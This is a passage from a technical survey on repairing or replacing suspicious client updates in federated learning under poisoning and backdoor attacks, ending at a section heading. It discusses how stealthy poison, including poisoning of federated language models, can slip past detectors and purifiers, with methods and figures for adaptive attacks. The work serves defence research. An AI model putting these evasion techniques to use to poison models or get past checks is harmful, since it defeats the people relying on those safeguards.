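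### Honest content and poison take the same path

A linear autoencoder shows what encoding and decoding can preserve. Suppose it subtracts the accepted mean, keeps the part of the remainder that its code can represent, and adds the mean back. The middle step is a projection $P$, which keeps some directions unchanged and deletes all directions at right angles to them. Write the flagged update as $g=h+b$, where $h$ is the honest counterpart and $b$ is the poison. Because $P$ is linear,

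$$P(h+b)=Ph+Pb, \qquad\text{so}\qquad r=a+P(h-a)+Pb .$$

The network handles honest content and poison in the same way, so any direction that can carry the contribution of a client with rare data can also carry poison. The linear CVAE from the previous section reduces the component along each direction by some fraction instead of keeping or deleting it, but the fraction is the same for honest content and poison.

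This gives an exact condition for when encoding helps. The replacement's error $r-h$ has two parts at right angles to each other: the honest deviation that $P$ deletes and the poison that it keeps. Dropping loses the deleted part as well, together with the honest deviation that $P$ would have kept. Comparing the squared lengths, repair beats dropping exactly when

$$\lVert Pb\rVert<\lVert P(h-a)\rVert .$$

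The repair must let through less poison than honest deviation. For several flagged updates, the same condition applies to the means of $h$ and $b$. An honest client flagged by mistake has $b=0$, so in this linear model repairing its update is never worse than dropping it.

In the ten-client example, suppose $P$ keeps only the second parameter. The honest counterparts differ from the accepted mean by 0.8 in that parameter, so repair helps as long as the mean poison there is below 0.8 in magnitude. With a mean poison of (3.0, −0.3), $P$ removes the large first component and the error is 0.13. A smaller mean poison of (0.0, −1.0) passes through unchanged and raises the error to 0.23, compared with 0.20 for dropping the suspicious updates.

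Real autoencoders are nonlinear, which can help against large amounts of poison because the network may map a very unusual input to a normal output instead of passing on the deviation in proportion. For small amounts of poison, any smooth network behaves almost linearly, so the linear argument applies most directly to subtle attacks. Even a perfect nonlinear network must give the same output for the same input and condition, so if a malicious client sends exactly what an honest client with unusual data would send, the network cannot preserve one update and correct the other.

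### What a flagged update still contains

How much honest information the server can recover depends on how the attacker made the update. In data poisoning, if the attacker alters a share $\varphi$ of the client's examples and the client takes one training step on all its data, its update is

$$g=(1-\varphi)\,g_{\text{clean}}+\varphi\,g_{\text{altered}},$$

where the two terms are the updates it would have sent after training on only the clean or only the altered examples. With 30% of the examples altered, the clean examples therefore contribute 70% of the update. With several local steps, the split is only approximate.

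Some honest information survives even when the attacker changes every label. For example, softmax regression, a simple classifier, has one weight vector for each of the ten digits. Suppose it trains on a picture $x$ of a five while it still assigns every digit a probability of 0.1. Ignoring the step size, training with the correct label adds $0.9x$ to the vector for five and subtracts $0.1x$ from each of the others. If the attacker labels the picture as a four, training instead adds $0.9x$ to the vector for four and subtracts $0.1x$ from each of the others, including the vector for five.

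The poisoned update still contains all of the picture's features, and its changes to the other eight vectors are correct. But its cosine similarity to its honest counterpart is −0.11, so it points slightly away from the honest update. To repair the poisoned update, a network would have to recognise the features of a five and move the large change to the right vector. It could learn to do this only if its training pool contained updates from clients with pictures of fives.

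Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, study attackers who can change labels but not the training software. Their example is a secure email system in which malicious users mark spam as legitimate. They simulated ten clients, one of which flipped its labels, on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In the most extreme non-IID test, each client held a single class, so only the malicious client had images of its class.

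In that test, plain averaging was more accurate than every robust method, including LFighter, which clusters the clients' gradients and discards the suspicious ones. No method matched plain averaging without an attack. On IID data, plain averaging was clearly less accurate than the robust methods with softmax regression, but nearly all methods did well with larger networks.

Their theory explains why plain averaging does better on strongly non-IID data. Let $\delta$ be the share of poisoned clients, $A$ the largest distance between a poisoned gradient and the honest mean, and $\xi$ the largest distance between an honest gradient and that mean. Plain averaging has an error of order $\delta^2A^2$, while the trimmed mean, which discards the extreme values of each parameter, has an error of order $\delta^2\xi^2/(1-2\delta)^2$. On strongly non-IID data, $A$ and $\xi$ are about equal, so with 40%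 poisoned clients the trimmed mean's bound is 25 times as large. The analysis requires $A$ to be bounded, which is reasonable for wrong labels but not for an attacker who can send any vector.

Repair has to outperform both dropping the flagged updates and leaving them untouched. Against label poisoning on strongly non-IID data, leaving them untouched may work better than repairing or dropping them.

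When an attacker fabricates the whole update, it may contain nothing about the client's own data. The attacks that Karimireddy and colleagues tested illustrate the range:

| Attack | What the malicious client sends | Information about its own clean data |
|---|---|---|
| Label flipping | The result of training on wrong labels | Features, attached to the wrong labels |
| Sign flipping | Its honest update with all signs reversed | Everything, but reversed |
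| LIE | The mean of the honest updates minus a small multiple of their standard deviation | None |
| IPM | A negative multiple of the mean honest update | None |
| Copying | Another client's honest update | None |

Sign flipping is a special case because a server that recognised it could recover the honest update exactly by multiplying by −1. An autoencoder does not do this automatically. If both flagged clients in the ten-client example flipped the signs of their updates, the projection onto the second parameter would give an error of 0.42, more than twice the error from dropping those updates.

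For the last three attacks, the flagged update contains no information about $h$. If the server has no other information specific to this client, its best estimate is close to the mean of the accepted updates, so replacing the flagged update has little advantage over dropping it. Past updates from the same client could improve the estimate if the client was honest when it sent them.

Tsai and colleagues claim that their replacements preserve information. This is most plausible for data poisoning, which the subtitle of their paper mentions. Fabricated updates may contain no honest information to preserve.

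### Why no method can always recover the honest average

Karimireddy and colleagues prove that the confusion between unusual honest clients and attackers limits every algorithm, however it processes the updates. A small version of their proof uses ten clients and a model with one parameter. Eight clients send updates that pull the parameter towards 0, and two pull it towards 5. There are two possible explanations:

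- All ten clients are honest, and two have unusual data. The best value is the average of their targets, which is 1.
- The two unusual clients are attackers imitating honest clients with such data. The best value for the eight honest clients is 0.

The server receives the same messages in both cases, so it must give the same answer in both. Plain averaging gives 1 and dropping gives 0. Each is right in one case and wrong by 1 in the other. The safest choice is 0.5, which is wrong by 0.5 in both cases. More training rounds do not help, because the messages remain identical.

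In the general version, $\delta$ is the share of malicious clients, and $\zeta^2$ is an upper bound on the mean squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their average. Karimireddy and colleagues show that, for some sets of clients, the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient is at least $\delta\zeta^2/4$ at the final model, whereas it would be zero at the best model. *Optimal Complexity in Byzantine-Robust Distributed Stochastic Optimization with Data Heterogeneity* (2025) uses a similar pair of indistinguishable problems to prove a limit for methods that use robust aggregation rules.

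A generative model trained on the clients' updates does not remove this limit, because its training pool is also the same in both cases. The result of Karimireddy and colleagues covers any algorithm that learns about the clients only from their messages. That includes the filter of Zafar and colleagues, although they claim it avoids the known error bounds, which they say apply only to aggregation rules. The filter's synthetic test images come from the global model, which the server builds from the clients' messages. A server can do better only with outside information, such as clean data of its own or a few clients it knows to be honest.

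The theorem also uses a different measure of success from the comparison with dropping above. Karimireddy and colleagues aim for the best model for the honest clients only. By that standard, a server that flags every attacker and nobody else reaches the target by dropping the flagged updates, and replacing them can only move the model away from it. Repairing attackers' updates makes sense only if the goal is also to learn from those clients' clean data, such as valuable patient records at a hospital whose computer has been hacked. Both standards count honest clients flagged by mistake.

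### When large models escape the limit

The limit is less severe if one model can suit every honest client. Researchers describe this with two numbers, $G$ and $B$, which bound how far the honest gradients spread around their mean $\nabla f$:

$$\text{mean squared distance}\le G^2+B^2\,\lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 .$$

$G$ measures how much honest clients still disagree at the best model. When $G=0$, all their gradients vanish there. Karimireddy and colleagues consider this typical of models with enough parameters to fit everyone's data. They prove that in this case a suitable robust rule reaches the best model despite attackers, as long as $\delta B^2$ is small enough.

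If $B$ is large, even a few attackers can prevent this. According to *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026), the share of attackers has to stay below $1/(2+B^2)$. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) cites a minimum error for any distributed algorithm with $b$ attackers among $n$ clients, of order

$$\frac{b}{n-(2+B^2)\,b}\,G^2 .$$

With 20 attackers among 100 clients, this is $0.33\,G^2$ for $B=0$ and $0.5\,G^2$ for $B=1$. For $B=2$, the attackers' 20% share exceeds the limit of 16.7%, so no algorithm can guarantee a useful result.

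Clients with rare data make $B$ large. Suppose most honest clients have zero gradients because the model already suits them, while a share $p$ of the honest clients hold a class it has not learned and all send the same gradient. Then $B^2=(1-p)/p$, so the limit on the attackers' share is $p/(1+p)$, or 4.8% for $p=5\%$. At this limit there are as many attackers as honest clients with the rare class. If the attackers send the opposite of the minority's gradient, the server cannot tell from the messages which group is honest. A generative model trained on these messages would have the same problem.

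### What exact recovery requires

Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, identify when a server can find exactly the best model for the honest clients. They assume that at most $t$ of $n$ clients are malicious and that each client has a cost function, which measures how badly a model fits its data. For convex, differentiable cost functions, the server can do this if and only if the clients have 2t-redundancy, meaning that any $n-2t$ honest clients have the same best models as all the honest clients together. With ten clients and up to two attackers, any six honest clients would have to be enough to determine the best models for all the honest clients.

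The proof that redundancy is necessary again compares two cases that the server cannot tell apart. In one, all clients are honest, and in the other, client $i$ is malicious but behaves the same way. The server returns the same model in both cases, so that model must minimize the total cost both with and without client $i$'s cost function. This is possible only if it also minimizes client $i$'s cost function alone. The same argument applies to every client, so a single model must minimize each client's cost function.

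*Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Federated Local SGD under 2f-Redundancy* (2021) points out that identical data distributions satisfy this condition. Clients with different data can also satisfy it if $n-2t$ of them have enough information to solve the whole problem. Random noise makes the exact condition hard to meet in practice, so *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (2021) replaces it with a version that allows a small error.

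When redundancy holds, the remaining honest clients can find the best model without the missing ones, so the server does not need to reconstruct the missing contributions. Good replacements might still speed up training. Without redundancy, the missing contributions matter more, but the server has little evidence from which to generate them.

Gupta and Vaidya note that the server would ideally minimise the true costs of all clients, including the malicious ones, but that this is generally impossible. Repair has the same aim. For non-negative cost functions that are independent, meaning that knowing some of them reveals nothing about the others, they settle for a weaker guarantee. The server finds a model whose total cost for all but at most $t$ of the honest clients is no higher than the lowest possible total for all honest clients, where $t$ is the number of potential attackers. The server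 may therefore neglect up to $t$ honest clients.

A system can also create redundancy deliberately. In *DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018), several computers receive the same training examples, and the server compares their answers. In one version, the server divides the computers into groups of $2s+1$, where $s$ is the largest number of attackers the system is designed to tolerate. All members of a group calculate the same sum of gradients, and the server accepts the majority's answer. Even if all $s$ attackers are in one group, the $s+1$ honest members outvote them. The server therefore recovers the exact sum, including the part assigned to the attackers, and trains the same model as it would without an attack.

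Chen and colleagues prove that guaranteeing this against $s$ attackers requires an average of at least $2s+1$ computers to process each example, which means five copies for two attackers and 41 for 20. A data centre can arrange this copying because it decides which computer receives which data. In federated learning, a hospital would have to share its patient records with at least four others to protect against two attackers, which federated learning is meant to avoid.

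## Substitutes that need no generative model

A CVAE is worth using only if it produces better replacements than a formula that needs no training. The simplest formulas reuse the mean of the accepted updates or an earlier update from the same client. Others predict how that earlier update would have changed, add synthetic updates before taking a median, or subtract what a malicious client has already contributed.

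### The accepted mean and the last trusted update

Replacing each flagged update with the mean of the accepted updates requires no update history and almost no computation. However, it is equivalent to dropping the flagged updates, so it serves mainly as a baseline.

A server can store the last update it accepted from each client and reuse it when the detector flags a new one, so the replacement is still specific to that client. Storing these updates takes about 2.2 gigabytes for 50 clients and a ResNet-18. The replacement does not depend on the flagged update, so an attacker can influence it only through earlier updates that the server accepted. If the server has never accepted an update from a client, it has no stored update to use.

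Stored updates also go out of date. In the one-parameter example from the section on training, client A's best value is 9 and client B's is 11. Suppose the detector flags A and accepts B, and the server last accepted an update from A ten rounds earlier:

| Round | A's honest update | Accepted mean (B only) | A's update from ten rounds earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| 50 | −0.09 | 0.11 | −0.09 |

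In round 10 the stored update is much worse than the accepted mean because the model has moved a long way since round 0. By round 50 the model has almost stopped moving, and the stored update is nearly exact.

As with a CVAE's training examples, the server can reduce this problem by storing A's difference from the mean of the others. Here the difference is −0.20 in every round, so adding it to the current accepted mean gives the correct value in both rounds, but in a real network it would drift.

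### FedRecover: predicting how an update would have changed

*FedRecover* (Cao, Jia and colleagues, 2022) addresses a related problem, which is that a server often identifies malicious clients only after they have poisoned the model. The server could remove them and retrain from the beginning, but the remaining clients would have to repeat all their work. FedRecover also restarts from the same initial model without the detected clients, but in most rounds the server estimates the remaining clients' updates from records of the first run.

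Simply replaying the stored updates does not work. When Cao and colleagues tried it, the resulting models performed close to random guessing, probably because honest clients' updates in the first run had partly counteracted the attack. Suppose an attacker joins A and B and sends −0.6 in every round. The parameter settles at 7, where A's update of 0.2 and B's update of 0.4 cancel the attacker's. If the server replays only the updates from A and B, nothing offsets them, and the parameter reaches 40.5 after 100 rounds, although the best value is 10.

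FedRecover therefore corrects each stored update for the difference between the two models. It works with gradients, or sign-reversed updates. Let $\bar w_t$ and $\bar g_t^k$ be the global model and client $k$'s gradient from round $t$ of the first run, and let $\hat w_t$ be the recovered model in the same round. The estimate is

$$\hat g_t^k=\bar g_t^k+\tilde H_t^k\,(\hat w_t-\bar w_t).$$

The matrix $\tilde H_t^k$ approximates the client's Hessian, which describes how the gradient of the client's loss changes as the model's parameters change. Client A's gradient at 7 is −0.2, and it rises by 0.1 for each unit the parameter increases. At 9, the formula gives $-0.2+0.1\times2=0$, which is correct because A's loss is lowest at 9.

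For a ResNet-18 with 11.2 million parameters, the full matrix would contain about 125 trillion numbers and take up 500 terabytes. FedRecover uses L-BFGS, a standard optimisation method, to calculate the product of the matrix and a vector without storing the matrix. In rounds where a client calculates its gradient exactly, FedRecover records how much the model and the gradient differ from those in the first run. In one dimension, the curvature is the change in the gradient divided by the change in the model. With many parameters, L-BFGS starts by assuming the same curvature in every direction, then adjusts it to match the recorded differences. FedRecover keeps only two pairs of differences for each client.

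Recovery needs a separate curvature estimate for each client. FLDetector uses the same kind of prediction to detect attackers, but with one approximate Hessian for all clients. Cao and colleagues found that this was too crude for recovery and could again leave the model close to random guessing.

### Why FedRecover still asks clients for exact updates

Estimation errors change the recovered model, which then makes later estimates less accurate. FedRecover limits this by asking the remaining clients for exact updates at certain points:

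- Clients train normally for the first 20 rounds, which provides the initial curvature data.
- They send exact updates every ten rounds after that, and the server uses them to refresh its curvature data.
- A client also sends an exact update whenever any number in its estimate is unusually large. The server sets this limit so that no more than one in a million values in the stored updates exceeds it.
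- All clients train normally for the last five rounds.

Without the checks for large values, this schedule requires exact updates in 222 of 2,000 rounds and saves 88.9% of the clients' work. The measured savings on MNIST were 87% to 89% in the main comparisons.

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, shopping records and smartphone motion data. On MNIST with 100 clients, 40 of them planting a backdoor, the attack success rate was 100% before recovery. Both FedRecover and complete retraining reduced it to 1%, with a test error of 7%. The recovered models were also about as accurate as retrained ones when the detector wrongly removed honest clients. With plain averaging, FedRecover did worse than retraining only when the detector missed at least 40% of the attackers.

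These results depend on both the exact corrections and the estimates. On MNIST under an untargeted attack, the test error was 7% for the full method, 37% without the periodic corrections and 26% without the check for large values. The error was 61% when clients trained only in the scheduled rounds and the server did not estimate the updates in between, though much of this increase is probably due to fewer training steps.

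If each estimated gradient is wrong by at most $M$, every client's loss has a curvature of at least $\mu$, and the server has removed every attacker, then errors provably do not accumulate without limit. For small learning rates, the recovered model eventually stays within roughly $2M/\mu$ of the fully retrained one. Neural networks do not satisfy the curvature condition, so the experiments are better evidence for them than the proof.

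A repair defence could apply FedRecover's formula to a flagged client, starting from the last update the server trusted, although FedRecover itself does not replace the updates of the clients it removes. In round 10 of the one-parameter example, this turns A's old update of 0.90 into $0.90-0.1\times6.51=0.25$, the correct value. However, the server would need exact updates from the same client to estimate its curvature and correct errors, and it cannot rely on a client it already suspects. The method therefore suits honest clients that the detector flags only occasionally. A persistent attacker has no honest history that the server could use to predict its update.

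### SecureAFL: estimates for absent clients

*SecureAFL* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula during training in asynchronous federated learning, where the server changes the model as soon as one client responds instead of waiting for a group. The server estimates what all the other clients would have sent and combines these estimates with the update it received.

First it checks the received update. If the client trained on model $w$ this time and $w'$ last time, and returned gradients $g$ and $g'$, the server calculates

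$$\frac{\lVert g-g'\rVert}{\lVert w-w'\rVert}.$$

This ratio measures how much the client's gradient has changed relative to the change in the model. It estimates the Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function can change. The server discards the update if its ratio is above the 80th percentile of all ratios so far. If the distribution of ratios stays the same, this rule rejects about a fifth of updates even when nobody attacks.

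The server then takes the coordinate-wise median of the estimates and the received update, if that update passed the check. With 50 clients, at least 49 of the vectors in every median are estimates. Each estimate starts from a client's most recent update, and the description of the method does not require that update to have passed the check. Gao and colleagues warn that the estimates for malicious clients "remain adversarial", which is why they use a median instead of an average. Starting from each client's last accepted update would reduce this problem, but not for attackers whose updates had passed the check.

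In tests on CIFAR-10 with 20% malicious clients, SecureAFL's error was 23% without an attack and between 26% and 30% under five backdoor attacks, all with an attack success rate of 10% or less. Under an attack designed with knowledge of the server's defence, its error was 35%, slightly worse than the 32% for Zeno++, which requires the server to have clean data.

The paper's ablation on Fashion-MNIST includes the closest available test of replacing rejected updates with estimates against simply dropping them. In one version, the server makes no estimates and leaves the model unchanged whenever it rejects an update. The table gives results in per cent for three settings. In the Min-Max attack, malicious updates stay as close to the honest ones as honest updates are to each other. In the Scaling attack, malicious clients plant a backdoor and enlarge their updates.

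| Version | Error, no attack | Error, Min-Max | Error, Scaling | ASR, Scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureAFL | 12 | 15 | 18 | 7 |
| Average instead of median | 12 | 35 | 40 | 36 |
| No estimates | 17 | 87 | 72 | 90 |
| No check of received updates | 16 | 90 | 34 | 41 |
| Estimates only | 41 | 45 | 57 | 49 |

SecureAFL does much better than the version without estimates, but that version also has no median, because it has only one update per round. The version that averages is a fairer comparison, and it still beats the one without estimates in all three settings. Part of its advantage may come from reducing the weight of each received update to one fiftieth, and any reasonably harmless filler vectors would have the same effect. A version that filled the other places with stored updates would show how much the prediction adds, but Gao and colleagues do not report one.

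The paper does report how accurate the estimates are. On Fashion-MNIST, the distance between the estimated and true updates was 81% of the true update's length in rounds 200 to 300 and fell to 59% after round 700. Guessing a vector of zeros would give 100%. An error of 59% means the estimate points within about 36 degrees of the true update, so it contains useful information. Whether using the estimate would beat dropping the update depends on which is closer to the true update, the estimate or the mean of the accepted updates. The paper doesn't report the mean's distance.

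The method takes little computation. With 50 clients and a network of 140,000 parameters, the reported running time was 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.02 for undefended asynchronous training. For a ResNet-18 and 50 clients, storing each client's last update and three differences would take about nine gigabytes. The computation needed for an estimate grows in proportion to the number of parameters, as Gao and colleagues calculate, because the L-BFGS steps in Cao and colleagues' paper only multiply a few long vectors. Cao and colleagues themselves state that it grows with the square of the number of parameters, which would make large networks impractical.

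### Fed-ADR: recovery within a window of rounds

*When Clients Are Orchestrated* (Shaaban, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) combines this kind of prediction with detection. Its framework, Fed-ADR, also includes a new attack, but the defence can be used separately. The server predicts each client's next update from the previous one and measures how far the actual update is from the prediction. It averages these distances over several rounds and tests whether the clients form one group or two. If there are two, it excludes the group with the larger distances.

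The server then recovers the affected ten-round window much as FedRecover does. The remaining clients send exact updates in the first two rounds, the last two, and every third round in between, and the server estimates the rest. Clients therefore still train in six of the ten rounds. Measured savings in client rounds were 11% to 38%, far less than FedRecover's.

With 5% to 45% attackers, recovered models reached 88% to 93% accuracy on MNIST and 77% to 86% on Fashion-MNIST. On MNIST, recovery took 0.81 to 2.49 minutes, while retraining took just over three, so recovery was 1.2 to 3.8 times as fast. In their abstract, however, Shaaban and colleagues claim at least a 20-fold reduction in computation. They warn that approximation errors accumulate over the rounds, which is why the server keeps requesting exact updates, and they attribute small fluctuations in the recovered accuracy to these errors.

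Like FedRecover, Fed-ADR estimates updates only for clients it classifies as honest. Its results therefore show that a server can save those clients some work, but not that replacing attackers' updates works better than leaving them out.

### FoundationFL: extra updates before a median

Synthetic updates can also make a robust aggregation rule harder to attack. *Do We Really Need to Design New Byzantine-robust Aggregation Rules?* (Fang, Nabavirazavi and colleagues, 2025) proposes FoundationFL, which keeps every received update and adds copies of one of them.

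FoundationFL adds copies of one client update before aggregation and needs neither history nor a detector. To choose the update, the server forms one artificial vector from the largest value of each parameter and another from the smallest. It selects the update whose distance to the nearer of these two vectors is greatest. With 100 clients, the server adds 50 copies of that update, then takes the median or trimmed mean of all 150 vectors. The copies make the collection more uniform, so extreme values have less influence.

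On MNIST with 20% attackers, the trimmed mean alone had an error of 27% under an attack designed against it. Adding the copies reduced this to 5%, the same as plain averaging without an attack. On Fashion-MNIST, the error fell from 47% to 19%. The convergence proof supports the method less strongly than these results do, because it assumes the server generates the synthetic updates from clean data, whereas the method copies a client's update.

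Fang and colleagues also tested synthetic updates from a very simple generative model. For each parameter, the server fitted a normal distribution to all received values and drew 50 new values from it. Under the same attack on MNIST, the error rose to 91%, much worse than with no synthetic updates. Under the Scaling attack, the backdoor succeeded every time.

A calculation with one parameter suggests why. Suppose 80 honest clients send 0 and 20 attackers send 100. A trimmed mean that removes the 20 highest and 20 lowest values returns 0. The distribution fitted to all 100 values has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 40. About a third of the synthetic values drawn from it are below 0, and most of the others lie between 0 and 100, where they survive trimming. With 50 synthetic values added, the same trimmed mean is about 12.5, so part of the attack now affects the result. A CVAE trained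 only on accepted updates is less exposed to this problem.

The copies do not restore contributions from clients with unusual data. They can make matters worse, because one client's update takes up 51 of the 150 places before trimming.

### Gradient purification: removing past contributions

Decentralised federated learning has no server, and each client exchanges models and gradients with its neighbours. *Gradient Purification* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2025) proposes GPD, a defence against data poisoning in this setting. Much like repair, GPD is meant to keep a malicious client's useful contributions. In the paper's example, the honest clients have digits 0 to 5, while a malicious client has 6 to 9 and mislabels only the sixes and nines. Excluding that client from training entirely would also remove its correctly labelled sevens and eights.

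GPD builds on gradient tracking. Each client maintains a running estimate $\gamma_i$ of the average gradient across the network, which it uses to change its model. If $\theta_i^t$ is client $i$'s model and $w_{ij}$ the weight it gives to neighbour $j$, the estimate changes by

$$\gamma_i^{t+1}=\sum_j w_{ij}\,\gamma_j^t+\nabla L_i(\theta_i^{t+1})-\nabla L_i(\theta_i^t).$$

A poisoned gradient that enters this estimate carries over into later rounds. In GPD, each honest client therefore keeps a separate record of the gradients taken from each neighbour and checks whether each record is consistent over time. When the client identifies a neighbour as malicious, it reduces that neighbour's weight to zero and removes all of its recorded gradients from the estimate at once. With ten neighbours and a ResNet-18, these records take up about 450 megabytes on each client.

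The client keeps its model, including everything it learned from the malicious neighbour. Li, Miao and colleagues argue that further training with purified gradients will preserve useful knowledge and gradually remove the poison, because only the useful knowledge helps with the main task. They report better accuracy than existing defences, particularly on non-IID data.

The argument is weaker for knowledge that no honest client shares. If no honest client has any examples of sevens, their gradients do nothing to preserve what the model learned about sevens, and later training may overwrite it. Honest clients' gradients may also do little to remove a backdoor.

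### Choosing a substitute

The methods differ most in what they know about the client whose update is missing or suspicious:

| Method | History needed | Use of the suspicious update | Cost | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted mean | None | None | Almost none | Identical to dropping, by derivation |
| Last trusted update | One accepted update per client | None | One stored vector per client | No direct test; replaying all updates fails |
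| FedRecover | All models and updates | None; removes the client | Up to 200 GB of storage in tests; clients train in about 11% of rounds | Matches retraining on four datasets |
| SecureAFL | Last update and a few differences per client | Included if it passes the check | 0.03 seconds instead of 0.02 on a small network | Five datasets, ten attacks |
| Fed-ADR | Models and updates from recent rounds | Detection only | 26% to 80% of retraining time | Recovery on two simple datasets |
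| FoundationFL | None | Stays in the median or trimmed mean | Distances and copies in each round | Much lower error than the same rule alone |
| Gradient purification | One record per neighbour | Removes its recorded gradients | One stored vector per neighbour | Accuracy gains under data poisoning |
| CVAE | Many clients' accepted updates | Can encode it | Large pool and regular retraining | ASR of 0%, but no comparison with dropping |

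Dropping flagged updates is usually good enough if clients hold similar data, and it is the safest choice when a client has no trusted history and its update appears fabricated.

When the detector flags a client that it normally accepts, the client's own history is more useful. The last trusted update, stored as a difference from the mean, is a reasonable choice late in training or when the client took part recently. The curvature correction is more useful when the model has moved further, but the client must have sent enough honest updates for the server to estimate the correction. This is possible for hospitals that take part in every round, but not for phones that take part once or twice.

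FedRecover is the better choice when the server discovers an attack after many rounds, since repairing new updates does not undo damage already in the model. Fed-ADR also undoes past damage, but over a shorter period. SecureAFL suits asynchronous training, where most clients are absent at any moment, and gradient purification suits networks without a server. FoundationFL is a good option when the server has no reliable detector and losing some contributions from unusual clients is acceptable.

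This leaves a fairly narrow role for the CVAE. It can combine a flagged update with patterns learned from other clients, so it could help a client that has little history but resembles the others. It can do so only if the flagged update still contains honest information, as it may after a false alarm or data poisoning.

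## How reconstruction fails and how attackers can exploit it

A repair defence can fail even when the flagged update contains honest information. The generative model may let poison through, learn from contaminated examples or expose clients' data. Published tests of repair cover few of these problems. Tsai and colleagues, for example, report no tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. Most of the relevant evidence comes from research on images and network weights. Where evidence is missing, small calculations can at least show how a failure would develop.

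### Poison that resembles honest updates

A server that repairs only flagged updates adds all the others to the average unchanged, so an attacker can avoid repair by sending updates similar to those from honest clients. *Graph Representation-based Model Poisoning on Federated Large Language Models* (Cai, Dong and colleagues, 2025) describes how attackers can learn the distribution of benign updates.

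Small changes are enough because they add up over many rounds. Suppose honest updates have standard deviation $s$ in some direction, and ten of 100 clients are malicious and shift their updates by $1.5s$ that way, which is within the normal range. This moves the average by $0.15s$ every round. Random differences among the 90 honest clients move it by about $0.1s$, but the direction changes from round to round. After 50 rounds, the malicious shifts total $7.5s$ and the random ones only about $0.7s$. In an untargeted attack, the real total would be smaller because the honest clients would pull the model back. They resist a backdoor less because their data does not contain the trigger.

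Poison can also survive the repair itself. In the linear autoencoder from the section on generating replacements, the projection $P$ keeps the part $Pb$ of the poison. The reconstruction error of the same network is

$$e=\lVert (g-a)-P(g-a)\rVert^2,$$

which measures only what $P$ deletes, so $Pb$ adds nothing to it. If a server uses one network for both detection and repair, the two steps have the same blind spot. Poison that does not raise the error would also pass through the repair.

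An untargeted attack of this kind eventually lowers accuracy, but a backdoor may leave no visible sign. The server can add a detector that relies on different evidence than the generative model does, such as the activation maps in FL-CLEANER. But an attacker who knows both checks can try to pass both, and every extra check is likely to flag more honest clients.

### Early attempts to purify images

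Researchers have studied this problem in more depth for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes that make a classifier give a wrong answer. "Purification" defences train a generative model on clean images, then pass each new image through it to try to remove the harmful changes before classification.

*MagNet* (2017) uses autoencoders in two ways. A detector rejects images with a large reconstruction error, and a "reformer" replaces the others with their reconstructions. On MNIST, MagNet raised accuracy under a strong attack from 0% to 99.5%. Accuracy on normal images fell only from 99.4% to 99.1%.

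MagNet was claimed to be secure against attackers who knew about the defence but not the parameters of its autoencoders. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, showed that keeping the parameters secret gave little protection. They trained their own autoencoders and created images that fooled them. These images also fooled MagNet 99% of the time on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The changes needed were 37% to 50% larger than for an undefended classifier, but still small. *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against L1-based Adversarial Examples* (2018) reported that another attack, which limits the changes to an image in a different way, got about 70% of its images past the default MagNet.

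Reconstruction can make an attack worse. Carlini and Wagner tested APE-GAN, which purifies images with a GAN, and found that the average distance from the clean originals was 4.3 for the attacked images and 5.8 for their reconstructions. The equivalent in a repair defence would be a replacement update that is further from the honest counterpart than the malicious update was.

Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa (2018) proposed Defense-GAN, which searches for an image that a generator can produce and that closely matches the input, then classifies that image instead. They reported that it worked consistently against different attacks. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) points out that the generator can itself produce images that the classifier gets wrong, and a perfect search would return those images unchanged. Defense-GAN's actual search is imperfect and does not preserve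 such images exactly, but a second attack still succeeded 45% of the time. The same paper reports that PixelDefend, another purifier, was only 9% accurate under attack, although its developers had claimed 46%.

### Diffusion purifiers and the current position

Diffusion models led to a new generation of purifiers. DiffPure (2022) adds noise to an image and then removes it step by step, so that small malicious changes disappear along with the noise. According to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025), DiffPure's reported robustness was comparable to that of adversarial training, which trains a classifier on attacked images.

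These purifiers are hard to test because a strong attack has to calculate how each pixel affects the final answer through dozens of denoising steps, which requires a lot of memory. Some tests therefore treat the purifier as if it returned its input unchanged. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) explains that this approximation works well for simple filters but not for diffusion models, which alter even clean images considerably. *ADBM* (2024) also describes earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure as insufficient. *DiffHammer* (Wang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) adds that testing an image only once underestimates the risk when an attacker can submit it repeatedly.

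Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, corrected errors in how earlier tests had calculated these effects. This lowered DiffPure's estimated accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 from 62.11% to 48.05%, both based on a single random purification of each image. When they purified each image ten times and counted any wrong answer as a successful attack, accuracy was at most 17.19%. A majority vote over the ten copies raised it to about 39%.

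Kassis and colleagues then designed an attack that spreads smooth changes over neighbouring pixels. It reduced accuracy to between 0% and 3.13% in all their tests, even with majority voting. The attack limits how visible the changes are but not their numerical size, so these results are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. They also prove that an accurate attack can steer the diffusion model into producing harmful images. They conclude that current diffusion purifiers are not a viable defence, although they still consider the approach promising.

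Work in 2025 and 2026 has not settled the question. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports a worst-case accuracy of 14.1% for a weak purifier with only nine diffusion steps. The attack behind this figure could process only 16 images a day on an A100 data-centre GPU. *TARO* (2026) confirms that two standard purifiers fall to 0.0% under the smooth attack and reports much better results for its own method. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* finds that purifiers rarely restore an image's original response and mostly smooth or redirect the harmful changes. This is consistent with *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which attributes such purifiers' resistance to randomness rather than an ability to remove the changes.

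### How far the comparison with images holds

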